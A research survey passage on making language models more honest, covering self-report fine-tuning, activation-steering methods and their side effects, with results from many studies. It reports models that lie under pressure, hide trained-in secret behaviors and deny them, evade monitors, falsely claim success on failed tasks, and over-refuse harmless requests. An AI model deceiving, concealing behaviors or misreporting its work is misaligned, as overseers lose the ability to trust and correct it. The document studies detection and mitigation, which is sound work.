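In a separate test on 500 ordinary prompts, Basani, Tan and Li found that the rate of false admissions rose from zero to 6% after the fine-tuning.

Since the trained model obeyed only 14 coded instructions, at least 89 of its 103 admissions described something it hadn't done. Some repeated the training phrases, such as "Yes, my last answer was not the truth." The hidden behavior was also fragile, as 500 examples of ordinary chat data cut obedience from about 82% to 8%. The self-report fine-tuning mostly erased the behavior that the model was supposed to admit, so researchers who count admissions also need to check that the misconduct still happens. For the same reason,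 the experiment doesn't show that self-report fine-tuning fails on goals learned in training.

Later training can also change how often a model admits failure. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, started with a small Qwen model that already admitted many of its failures on arithmetic puzzles. They ran the same reinforcement learning 20 times, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures. Smaller tests on Gemma and Phi models showed less spread.

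Rewarding admissions directly can help, but only while the model still makes some, because reinforcement learning can't strengthen a response the model never gives. Feng and colleagues also tried a KL penalty on failed answers, to preserve the model's habit of admitting failure. The penalty roughly halved the spread in admissions, but the model solved somewhat fewer puzzles. With a larger Qwen model, it cut false claims of success from 27% to 14% of failures, and the model solved slightly more puzzles. A developer who relies on self-reports should therefore test them again after any further training, preferably over several runs.

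### An admission comes after the act

OpenAI says that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it". Li, Phuong and Tan found the same for self-report fine-tuning, which did not significantly change how often GPT-4.1 completed its hidden goals or evaded a monitor. A report that reached only the developer would not help a parent who had already read the antibiotic dose.

A report can prevent harm only if someone acts on it. A developer could hold back an answer until a monitor has read the report, or use admissions to find and repair training tasks that reward cheating. Penalizing the model for what it admits would be riskier, because that would restore its incentive to deny misbehavior. Reports also follow a fixed structure, so they may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues therefore see reports as a complement to monitoring the model's written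 reasoning, and want other methods to improve the answers themselves.

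## Making a model more honest by steering its activations

Activation steering shifts a model's activations toward a pattern associated with honesty while the model is writing its answer, whereas a confession comes afterward. Steering doesn't change the weights, so a developer can adjust its strength or switch it off at any time.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) includes two lines of work from 2023 in its history of the method. Andy Zou and colleagues developed representation engineering, which uses directions in a model's activations to control several safety-related behaviors. Kenneth Li and colleagues developed inference-time intervention, which uses probes to choose components of the model and steers only those.

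Researchers can also use a direction found this way to measure honesty. *The Road To Honest AI*, a commentary on representation engineering, describes a conversation in which a model truthfully gave its grade as a D, but the honesty reading dipped at that word. The model had given D a probability of 39.8% and the false answer C 37.3%, and the researchers concluded that it had been close to lying. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) uses a steering vector for lying in the same way, and the signal is strongest on the words that make up the lie.

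### Building an honesty vector

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new list of activations. Llama-3.3-70B, the main model that Herbster and colleagues steered, has 80 layers. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Write scenarios in which the model has something to hide. In each of 50 training scenarios, the system prompt gives the model a role and describes a mistake it made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The affected user then asks about it. The prompt has two versions, which differ only in a closing instruction to tell the truth or to deflect.
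2. Have the model answer both versions in its own words.
3. Record the activations at each layer and average them over the tokens of each answer.
4. Train a classifier to separate the honest averages from the dishonest ones. Its weights give the direction.
5. Try different layers and strengths on new scenarios, and keep the combination that makes the answers most honest while keeping them fluent.
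6. Shift the activations along the direction at the chosen layer whenever the model runs.

The mistake is in the system prompt, so a false answer can't come from ignorance. An answer that leaves the mistake out also counts as dishonest. Because both versions share the same role, mistake and question, the classifier can't separate them by topic. It could still learn something that accompanies honesty, such as an apologetic tone, so the vector also needs testing on quite different kinds of lies.

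The classifier is a logistic regression. Write $\mathbf{h}$ for a list of activations, and let the classifier estimate the probability that it came from an honest answer as $\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)$. Dividing the weights by their length gives a direction of length one, and multiplying that direction by the activations gives their position along it:

$$\hat{\mathbf{v}} = \frac{\mathbf{w}}{\|\mathbf{w}\|}, \qquad \rho = \hat{\mathbf{v}}\cdot\mathbf{h}.$$

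Suppose a model had only two activations and the direction was $(0.6, 0.8)$. A token with activations $(1, 2)$ would be at position $0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2$. Moving it one unit along the direction would change its activations to $(1.6, 2.8)$ and its position to 3.2. The classifier also gives a boundary, $m = -b/\|\mathbf{w}\|$, where it assigns equal probability to honesty and dishonesty.

A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract the average dishonest activations from the average honest ones. On Llama this gave almost the same direction as the classifier, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 means the same direction. On Qwen3.6-27B, the second model Herbster and colleagues steered, the similarity was 0.80, because the honest and dishonest activations overlapped more. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) instead finds a direction at every layer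 and steers all the layers at once, using as few as 64 labeled prompts.

The choice of layer matters a great deal. Herbster and colleagues tried every layer and had another model rate the answers from 0 to 100, separately for honesty and coherence (fluency and grammar). They kept the most honest setting that retained at least 90% of normal coherence. The best layer was 26 of 80 in Llama and 32 of 64 in Qwen, so a developer can't just copy the setting from one model to another.

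The right steering strength also varies. After a pilot experiment had negligible or inconsistent effects across models, *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) set the strength at each layer to a multiple of that layer's typical activation size.

### Three rules for moving a token

Herbster and colleagues compared three rules for step 6. In these rules, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average positions of honest and dishonest answers, $\sigma^+$ is the standard deviation of the honest ones, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength.

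The fixed-vector rule is the traditional method. It moves every token by the same amount, whether or not anything is wrong with it:

$$\rho' = \rho + \alpha(\mu^+ - \mu^-).$$

The target rule moves only tokens below the boundary, and sends them all to the same position on the honest side:

$$\rho' = \mu^+ + \alpha\sigma^+ \quad \text{if } \rho < m.$$

The reflection rule also moves only tokens below the boundary, but it moves each one in proportion to its distance from the boundary. With $\alpha = 1$, a token ends up as far above the boundary as it was below it:

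$$\rho' = \rho + 2\alpha(m - \rho) \quad \text{if } \rho < m.$$

Suppose the boundary is 0, the honest average is 2, the spread is 1 and the strength is 1. The fixed vector also depends on the dishonest average, so let that be −2, which makes the vector 4 units long. Three tokens would move as follows:

| Starting position | Fixed vector | Target rule | Reflection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
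| −0.1 | 3.9 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The target and reflection rules don't move the token at 0.5, while the fixed vector moves it to 4.5. These two rules differ on the token at −0.1, which is barely on the dishonest side and may have nothing to do with lying. The target rule moves it by 3.1 units and the reflection rule by only 0.2.

The strengths that worked best on Llama were much higher than 1. The target rule used a strength of 36, which in this example would move both of the tokens that were below the boundary to 38, far beyond an ordinary honest answer. The reflection rule used a strength of 4, which would move the token at −1 to 7 and the one at −0.1 to only 0.7.

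### How much more honest did the models become?

Herbster and colleagues first tested steering on 112 new scenarios about the model's own mistakes. They then used the same vector on MASK, Ren and colleagues' test of lying under pressure, and in other settings unlike the training scenarios. The table gives results for Llama:

| Test | No steering | Fixed vector | Target rule | Reflection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
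| Honesty about its mistakes when told to deflect (0–100) | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| MASK honesty | 53.6% | 77.1% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| MASK honesty after harmful fine-tuning | 46.2% | Not reported | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Deception game, wins for the side that isn't lying | 49% | Not reported | 95% | 80% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 82.2% | About 69% | 65.8% | 78.9% |

**Mistakes the model was told to hide.** All three rules recovered more than half of the honesty that the instruction to deflect had removed. The scores may be slightly high, because the researchers used them to choose the steering layer and strength. A system prompt asking for honesty scored 93 without steering, so a developer who controls the prompt would do better to use one. Steering is more useful when someone else has written the prompt, or when the dishonesty comes from training.

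Steering only the tokens the model generated worked much worse than also steering the prompt. The target rule, for example, scored 42 instead of 77. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer. If so, some of the gain may come from weaker obedience to the system prompt, which may also explain some of the admissions after self-report fine-tuning.

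The gains lasted through longer conversations. In 20 scenarios, a simulated user asked about a different part of a cover-up in each of five turns, and the steered model was almost as honest as one with an honest prompt. The steered model repeated itself most with the fixed vector and least with the reflection rule.

On MASK, the target rule cut Llama's dishonesty rate by about 60%, from 46.4% to 18.8%. The gains were larger on well-known facts and facts supplied in the prompt than on statistics, the category that would include the press statement about poverty rates. MASK's usual scoring favors evasive or inconsistent models, so if Herbster and colleagues used it, a model that steering had only confused could look more honest. This is a concern because the target rule also reduced Llama's general knowledge score by 16 points.

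The results on Qwen are therefore more convincing. The target rule raised Qwen's MASK score from 63.2% to 78.4% and changed its general knowledge score by less than a point, so confusion is unlikely to explain the gain.

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated tasks, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial data, which lowered its MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tuned model then raised the score well above 56.3%, even though the steering vector came from the model before this fine-tuning.

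That could be useful because a developer could build a vector from a version they trust and use it on later ones. But honesty steering only partly reversed the rise in misaligned answers. Their rate had gone from zero to 40.7%, and steering lowered it to 24.2% with the target rule and 20.8% with the reflection rule. One narrow fine-tuning run also changes a model less than a full round of post-training, so the vector might not work on every later version.

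In *Among Us*, a few impostors must lie to the other players, called crewmates, to win. When only the two impostors were steered, the crewmates won far more often. The researchers argue that the impostors must have become more honest, because the two selective rules don't measurably reduce ability. But in their own results, the target rule did measurably reduce Llama's ability, so some of the rise in the crewmates' win rate to 95% may have come from impostors playing worse. The rise to 80% under the reflection rule is better evidence of greater honesty.

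Steering that makes an impostor confess can also spoil the game, since the players have agreed to be deceived. It could interfere with other legitimate uses, such as practicing a negotiation against an opponent who bluffs.

**Hidden behaviors.** AuditBench consists of models trained to have a secret behavior and to deny having it. An investigating agent must identify the behavior. The agent succeeded 42% to 44% of the time without steering, 35% to 39% with the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool, and 83% to 91% with the new vector and the selective rules.

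These models had learned the secret in training, so weaker obedience to a system prompt can't easily explain this result. Auditing may also be the most practical use for steering. An auditor usually needs the model to reveal information for only a short time, and can tolerate some loss of general ability that users would not accept.

### What the gains cost in general ability

The fixed vector reduced Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, by about 13 points. It moves every token, including those in ordinary questions that don't encourage lying. The target rule reduced the score even more, although it should have avoided this problem. On Llama, tokens from ordinary questions often fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the rule treated them as dishonest and moved them far. The reflection rule moved tokens near the boundary only slightly, and the score fell by about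 3 points.

Steering did more damage on open-ended requests. When a judge compared Llama's steered answers with its normal ones, the steered answers won about 42% of the time under the reflection rule and about 9% under each of the other two rules. A win rate of 50% would mean no loss. A developer who used the target rule to get the highest MASK score would have a model that answered most everyday requests worse.

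The search for the best setting missed this problem because it measured coherence but not ability. All three settings passed, with coherence scores of 87 to 89, compared with 95 for the honest model without steering. A coherent answer can still be wrong, so developers should also test the model on ordinary questions with known answers when choosing the steering strength.

The target rule's losses seem to depend on where the boundary falls for a particular model and behavior. On Qwen, both selective rules kept the MMLU score within about 2.5 points of normal. The researchers also steered Llama away from toxicity, a behavior they had not used to develop the rules. The target and reflection rules won 44% to 53% of comparisons with the unsteered model at every strength tried, while the fixed vector won 6% at the strength that worked best against toxicity.

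Llama took about 61 milliseconds per token with or without steering, because each rule adds only a small calculation at one layer.

### Why did other studies find that steering works poorly?

Steering did much worse in several earlier comparisons. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many ways of controlling the output of two small Gemma models. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Methods based on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of features, were not competitive.

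That result may partly reflect how the researchers chose the features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) selected and labeled features differently and came close to AxBench's fine-tuning results. But AxBench tests whether a method can introduce a chosen concept into a model's answers, so neither paper shows how well steering improves honesty.

Two other studies tested honesty directly. According to Herbster and colleagues, a 2025 study by Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found that steering reduced dishonesty on MASK by only about 15%, and that fine-tuning worked better. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used Chinese models that often give false answers on topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer the same questions correctly, which suggests they have the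 information but have learned to suppress it.

Casademunt and colleagues tried several methods, including steering, to get true answers to 90 such questions from two Qwen3 models. The most reliable were fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, showing the model earlier questions with truthful answers, and having it continue plain text instead of replying as an assistant. Steering was less reliable. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model revealed 26% of the relevant facts normally and 73% after honesty fine-tuning.

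Some of these methods may have worked by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. Fine-tuning on an ordinary chat dataset and filling the prompt with unrelated conversations also made the answers more truthful. But fine-tuning on honest examples worked better than fine-tuning on ordinary chat data, so disruption alone doesn't explain its advantage over steering.

Herbster and colleagues attribute much of the gap between their results and earlier ones to better training data and a more careful choice of layer. Their figures give this some support, because even the fixed vector, the traditional way to steer, cut Llama's dishonesty on MASK by about half with their data and layer. The new steering rules therefore can't explain most of the improvement, although differences between models or a higher steering strength might.

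The study by Casademunt and colleagues fits the explanation about data. They built their main steering vector from pairs in which the model's statement was identical and only the instruction to be truthful or false differed. Such a vector might capture the instruction more than the act of lying. Herbster and colleagues instead used answers in which the model had lied.

The explanation about layers is less convincing here. Casademunt and colleagues tried only two layers, halfway and three-quarters of the way through each model, so they would have missed the best layer in Llama, which was about a third of the way through. But they used Qwen models, and the best layer in Qwen3.6-27B, a different Qwen model, was exactly halfway.

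Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, give more direct evidence that the choice of layers matters. They steered seven models with between 1 and 14 billion weights and tested them on MASK. Steering a single layer lowered honesty in two of the models, even though the researchers had searched for the best layer and strength. They then spread the steering over many layers, giving layer $\ell$ the strength

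$$\alpha_\ell = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\ell-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

so that it was strongest at a central layer $\mu$ and faded on either side, with $\sigma$ setting how gradually. The table shows the MASK scores for three of the models:

| Model | No steering | One layer | Many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

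Spreading the steering across layers gave the best score in all of the seven models except Mistral. Steering more layers was not enough by itself. When the researchers concentrated the same total strength in a block around Llama's best single layer, its score fell to 11.9, well below its score without steering.

Góral and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models toward the same honest pattern using LoRA. The fine-tuned Llama scored 28.2 and the fine-tuned Qwen 29.8, so steering many layers beat this kind of fine-tuning on both models. But they didn't measure general ability, and their scores seem to include the quarter of MASK they used to choose the settings.

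Together, these studies show that a poorly built vector or a bad choice of layer can make steering look useless, but not that good steering beats good prompting or fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues didn't try either alternative on MASK, and didn't vary the data and layer separately to see how much each contributed. A fair comparison would use one model, give each method the same data and effort to find good settings, and measure both honesty and general ability.

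The choice of test model also matters, because steering can't bring out an honest belief that a model doesn't have. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) found that models trained to lie for research often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. When steering fails on such a model, the vector may be weak, or the model may have no hidden belief to reveal.

### Can one direction cover every kind of lie?

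Herbster and colleagues used a vector from scenarios about concealing a mistake, but it also worked on MASK, in a deception game and on models with hidden behaviors. This is good evidence that different kinds of lying share something inside Llama. However, they ran the hidden-behavior test only on Llama, and they cite research suggesting that different kinds of non-compliance correspond to different directions.

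Research on lie detection gives more reason for caution. In EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, all five linear probes tested gave reversed readings on at least one unfamiliar dataset. Adding a steering vector that pointed the wrong way on some kind of lie could make the model less honest. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that detectors trained on some kinds of lie generalized poorly to others. These results don't contradict those of Herbster and colleagues, because a direction can be a poor detector and still steer well. But they suggest that a developer should test the vector on each kind of dishonesty that matters for the intended use.

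Steering requires access to the model's activations. A company can steer its own models, and anyone can steer a model with downloadable weights, but a customer who only sends requests to a closed model can't. People with this access can also make a model less honest. Beaglehole and colleagues did this to a Llama model. Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, made another model more or less honest by adding or subtracting a vector, then trained that vector into the weights.

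Even a perfect honesty vector wouldn't correct a model that shared the parent's mistake about antibiotics. If the model knew better, steering might make it say so, but we still wouldn't know whether it would withhold the child's dose. Herbster and colleagues measured general ability, fluency and repetition, but didn't test whether honesty steering changed how models handled harmful requests, private information or people from different groups. They measured toxicity only when steering against it, and they leave refusal to future work.

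## Checking what else steering changes

Steering, like training, can change properties it wasn't meant to change. Researchers have measured these side effects mostly for vectors built for purposes other than honesty, but their results suggest what a developer should check before using an honesty vector.

### Measuring the intended change and the side effects

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, compared five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They steered each model against two kinds of hallucination (contradicting a supplied text and making up facts) and two kinds of bias (stereotyping and agreeing with toxic statements). They also suppressed refusal, to study how a model's safeguards interact with its other behavior.

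After steering for one target, they tested the model on 18 datasets covering nine areas, which they call "perspectives". Five were the targets themselves. The other four were social behaviors (such as sycophancy), reasoning, "epistemic integrity" (which includes TruthfulQA), and moral and political judgment.

Write $y_d$ for the model's score on dataset $d$ before steering and $y'_d$ for its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1. Let $T$ be the datasets for the target and $O$ all the others. Siu and colleagues calculate

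$$\text{Effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{d \in T}\frac{y'_d - y_d}{1 - y_d}, \qquad \text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d \in O}(y'_d - y_d)^2}.$$

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement in the target behavior that steering achieved. Entanglement is the typical size of the changes in other behaviors, with extra weight on large ones.

Suppose steering against hallucination raises the share of answers without made-up facts from 60% to 70%. That is 10 of a possible 40 points, so its effectiveness is 10/40, or 0.25. On four other tests, the model's scores change by −7, −1, +1 and +7 points. The squares of these changes average 25, so entanglement is the square root of 25, which is 5 points, or 0.05. A simple average of the four changes would be zero because the gains and losses cancel out.

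Only the effectiveness measure adjusts for the starting score, because a high score is harder to improve. Adjusting side effects the same way would exaggerate some of them. For example, a rise from 99% to 100% on an unrelated test would count as the full possible improvement, although hardly anyone would notice the difference.

Entanglement includes improvements as well as harm, so Siu and colleagues also separated the two. Of 990 changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes tended to be larger and made up 84.3% of the sum of the squared changes.

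### Which properties changed most?

The table shows average entanglement in percentage points. It leaves out political views, where a shift in either direction is neither better nor worse.

| Area affected | Suppressing refusal | Steering against hallucination | Steering against bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviors | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgment | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
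| Hallucination | 3.2 | Target | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | Target |
| Refusal | Target | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Siu and colleagues call social behaviors the most vulnerable, with scores worsening by up to 76%. This group covers sycophancy, favoring particular brands, claiming human traits and trying to prolong conversations. Much of the damage came from suppressing refusal, which few developers would want to do. Steering against hallucination worsened moral judgment more than it worsened social behaviors.

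Reasoning hardly changed, which seems to conflict with the 16-point fall in general knowledge that Herbster and colleagues saw in Llama-3.3-70B. The difference may come from how strong the steering was. Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that noticeably changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts, so their reasoning result applies to fairly gentle steering. Herbster and colleagues looked for the most honest setting that kept the text coherent.

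Steering against hallucination also changed the models' answers to political questions. It reduced hallucination in both Gemma and Llama, but moved Gemma to the left and Llama to the right. Across all the models and methods, the shifts ranged from 28% left to 25% right. A developer who saw a method shift one model to the left couldn't assume that it would shift another the same way.

In the political tests, Llama often chose neither of the two opinions offered, so the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to each. The results therefore don't show what the models would tell a user.

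The scores for social behaviors are also rough. Each of these tests has only about 110 prompts, and GPT-4o judged answers limited to 64 tokens. Siu and colleagues advise treating the results as trends, not precise measurements.

### Steering only the relevant prompts

Steering only on relevant prompts can reduce side effects. In conditional steering, a program compares the prompt's activations with a reference direction and applies the steering vector only if they are similar enough. An honesty vector might then change the model's answers to questions about its own mistakes but not to requests for recipes.

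When Siu and colleagues removed their usual filter on strong settings, steering became more effective against hallucination, but its side effects often more than doubled. Adding the condition kept most of the gain with much smaller side effects.

Conditional steering worked less well for bias, because the bias questions looked too much like ordinary prompts and the program often steered when it shouldn't have. Some side effects remained even when the program steered on the right prompts. For example, conditional steering against one kind of hallucination left Llama more biased and worse at moral judgment.

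*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes three newer methods that refine the idea. One adjusts the steering strength to the prompt, another monitors the model's internal state, and the third learns to leave harmless prompts almost unaffected. All of them still depend on recognizing which prompts call for steering, so a developer needs to test how often they steer by mistake as well as what happens when they steer correctly.

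### Do overlapping directions explain the side effects?

Siu and colleagues suggest that steering may have side effects because a model represents more concepts than it has activations, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. Suppose a model had two activations, with honesty along $(1, 0)$ and bluntness along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Moving a token's activations two units toward honesty would also move them $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$ units toward bluntness.

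Siu and colleagues present this as a hypothesis they did not test. If it were the whole explanation, a developer could predict side effects by measuring the similarity between steering vectors. Steering toward either of two traits would also shift the other by the same amount. In the example, moving the token two units toward bluntness would move it 1.2 units toward honesty.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* that real side effects are less tidy. They studied 67 behaviors, such as taking initiative, being thorough and disclosing uncertainty, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Between 47 and 52 of these had a vector that reliably changed the behavior itself.

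The researchers tried each vector at five strengths on up to 96 prompts, ranging from coding problems to angry complaints. A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviors. If each step up in strength changed a score by 0.05, the four steps from lowest to highest would change it by 0.2.

Between 33% and 50% of possible behavior pairs were linked, so steering one behavior typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median change among linked pairs was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007. Many links came from a common tendency to make answers more elaborate or more terse. A developer who steers for honesty should therefore check whether answers also became longer or shorter.

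The effects often depended on which behavior the researchers steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the model to be thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs where each behavior significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had opposite effects like these.

Similarity can't predict such a pair, because it is the same whichever vector comes first. Similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Similarity to a refusal vector also failed to predict effects on refusal, so low similarity doesn't show that a vector is safe. Overlap may still contribute to side effects, but comparing vectors isn't enough to find them.

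### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues also tried to forecast side effects without steering the model. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect ordinary answers from the unsteered model and score them for all 67 behaviors.
2. For each behavior, train a probe that predicts its score from the activations at a later layer.
3. Learn how activations at the layer to be steered relate to those at the later layer.
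4. Use that relationship to estimate what the steering vector will become by the later layer, and measure how far it points along each probe.

Each behavior has a vector that produces it and a separate probe that detects it. The forecast for how steering behavior $i$ affects behavior $j$ is $r_j \cdot Wv_i$, where $v_i$ is the vector for behavior $i$, $r_j$ is the probe for behavior $j$ and $W$ is the learned relationship between the layers. The forecast for how steering thoroughness affects uncertainty therefore uses a different vector and probe from the reverse forecast, and the two can have opposite signs.

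For the 10% of effects it predicted would be largest, the method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting how large each effect would be. Looking at which behaviors had changed most under other vectors predicted size better than the method did.

A developer who relied on the forecasts alone would still predict the wrong direction for about a quarter of the major effects. Forecasts are more useful for choosing what to test, especially when there are dozens of behaviors and time to measure only some of them carefully.

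The underlying scores agreed closely with those from a second judge model, but human ratings matched the first judge's ordering on only four of fifteen important behaviors. The forecasts may therefore predict a judge model's ratings better than a person's.

### What happens when a model is steered toward a personality?

Developers may want an assistant to sound cheerful or sympathetic, which seems unrelated to trust. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B toward emotions and personality traits, then tested the steered model on TrustLLM, a benchmark that covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy and ethics.

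Steering toward either joy or anger made the model less likely to correct a false claim in a question. Making an assistant more cheerful for worried parents could therefore make it more likely to accept the mistaken belief about antibiotics. Joy also made the model more biased and less careful with private information. Anger made its language more toxic but reduced leaks of private information, perhaps because the model gave shorter answers and refused more often.

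Steering personality traits also had side effects. Steering toward agreeableness made the model agree with more stereotypes, while steering toward conscientiousness reduced toxicity. Not all of the results match what people might expect from the trait. For example, the researchers expected steering toward anger to increase bias, but it had little effect.

Prompting the model to express an emotion, instead of steering it with a vector, also worsened its ethical judgments, so some side effects seem to come from the personality itself. A developer should repeat the trust tests after changing an assistant's tone by either method.

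### Checking closely related behavior

Work on over-refusal shows why a few general tests aren't enough. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered four models with up to 8 billion weights to answer harmless requests that the models had mistaken for harmful ones. One was a request for instructions on making a realistic prop knife for a play.

They checked whether steering preserved general abilities and closely related behavior (here, refusing requests that really are harmful), and whether that related behavior persisted on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Most earlier studies had checked only general abilities or nothing at all.

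Steering reduced over-refusal. Before steering, Llama-3.2-3B answered 68% of the harmless requests in the main test, and the five methods raised this to between 84% and 100%. Steering mostly preserved general abilities, although one method cut Qwen-2.5-7B's general knowledge score from 62% to 33%.

Steering a model for a harmless purpose can also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, as Goyal and Daumé, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, and *AOR-Bench* (2026) found.

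Unfamiliar prompts can reveal problems in other kinds of steering too. In a second experiment, *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) steered models to answer from a supplied text instead of from memory. One method raised accuracy on that task by 21 points and slightly improved accuracy when there was no text. But accuracy fell by 17 points when the text contained distracting information, a drop that tests with only clean texts would not have shown.

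Steering toward more refusal has the opposite side effect. In *OPIUM* (2026), a standard refusal vector cut the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B answered from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also cut the share of harmless requests it answered fully from 56.3% to 38.4%. A revised method that aimed to protect harmless requests raised the share of those answered fully to 61.3%, above the unsteered level. However, it lost most of the safety gain, as the model then answered 27.5% of harmful requests.

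Sycophancy needs a two-sided test for the same reason. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) steered Llama-3-8B away from agreeing with users and tested both sides of each topic. The model became less likely to agree with false statements, but also with true ones, such as that the Earth is round. A model steered this way might disagree with a parent who correctly says that antibiotics don't work on flu.

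Buchan found that the model represented the two kinds of agreement differently, but the steering vector affected both. Even when we can detect a difference inside a model, we may not be able to use it for steering.

A single score for the target can also make steering look more precise than it is. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* tested steering meant to reduce stereotypes in models before and after fine-tuning. The steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the original models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. Combined scores hid this difference. Testers should look at which answers changed as well as how much the total score changed.

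### Testing different strengths and languages

A vector that looks harmless at one strength may cause serious problems at another. Banayeeanzade and colleagues steered every layer of Llama-3.1-8B toward emotions. At a strength of 0.55, about 73% of the answers expressed the intended emotion and fluency averaged 4.5 out of 5. At 0.80, the share rose to 92% but fluency fell to 2.4. The researchers therefore excluded settings with fluency below 4 from further analysis.

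In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 control methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma models. Side effects generally grew with steering strength. Any steering method that expressed a chosen concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. But some weak settings improved other scores, so developers should test low strengths as well as the highest one they might use.

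Like AxBench, this study tested chosen concepts, not honesty, but it gives developers a useful comparison between steering and prompting. Developers have little reason to steer a model if a prompt achieves the same improvement with fewer side effects.

Changing the language of the prompt often made the side effects worse. On Gemma-2-2B, a vector built from average differences expressed its concept about as strongly in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English. But steering lowered the score for how well answers addressed the request by 0.61 on a two-point scale in those languages, compared with 0.27 in English. Good results in English therefore don't show that a vector is safe to use in other languages.

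### Do results on small models apply to large ones?

The studies by Siu, Ong, and Yang and Jiang tested models with 1.5 to 12 billion weights. Some patterns were consistent within that range. In all three sizes of Qwen that Siu and colleagues tested, suppressing refusal affected social behaviors more than anything else.

Other results varied widely with model size. For one method of reducing bias, Siu and colleagues divided effectiveness by entanglement, so a higher figure means more benefit for each unit of side effects. The result was −2.75 for the smallest Qwen, 0.54 for the middle one and 6.88 for the largest. The method increased bias in the smallest model but reduced it in the largest, so a developer who tested only the smallest would have rejected it.

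There is less evidence from larger models. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found similar trends in how well emotional steering worked on a 70-billion-weight Llama, but their trust results come from the 8-billion-weight version. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* that one common method became less effective as models grew from 7 to 70 billion weights. A developer might respond by steering more strongly, which could also increase the side effects.

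Tests on small models can help researchers choose which properties to test and which methods to try first, but they can't show how large a side effect will be in a much larger model, or that a property will be unaffected. Herbster and colleagues found a fall in general knowledge in a 70-billion-weight model, so size doesn't prevent side effects.

### A procedure for checking a steering vector

A developer who wants to use an honesty vector could check it as follows:

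1. **Choose the properties before looking at any results.** Besides honesty, measure factual accuracy, calibration, refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal, privacy, fairness, sycophancy, general ability and fluency. Use forecasts to add behaviors that might otherwise be missed.
2. **Set up comparisons.** Test the unsteered model, the same model with a prompt asking for honesty, and the model with a random vector of the same size. The random vector shows how much scores change when the direction has no particular meaning.
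3. **Try at least five strengths.** Start close to zero and continue until the text begins to break down. Include the strength intended for use and test every property at each setting.
4. **Use familiar and unfamiliar prompts.** Include ordinary requests, long conversations, distracting information and every language the model will serve. Test both sides where possible, with true and false claims from users, and with harmful requests (plain and disguised) alongside harmless ones that resemble them.
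5. **Use enough prompts to detect the changes that matter.** A score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 110 prompts and 1.6 points with 1,000. Have people check a sample of the judge model's scores.
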